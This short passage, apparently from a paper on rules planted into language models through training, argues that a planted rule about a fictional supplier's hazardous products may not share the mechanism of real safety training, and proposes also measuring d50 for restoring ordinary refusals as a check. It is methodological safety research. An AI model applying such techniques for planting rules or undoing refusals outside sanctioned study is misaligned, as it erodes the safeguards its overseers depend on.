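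A planted rule about a fictional supplier's hazardous products is recent and narrow, so it may not use whatever mechanism a developer's long safety training builds. Researchers should therefore also measure d50 for restoring ordinary refusals in the same models. If it were far lower than the d50 values for the planted safety rules in the "available" cell, the planted rules would be a poor guide to real safety traits.
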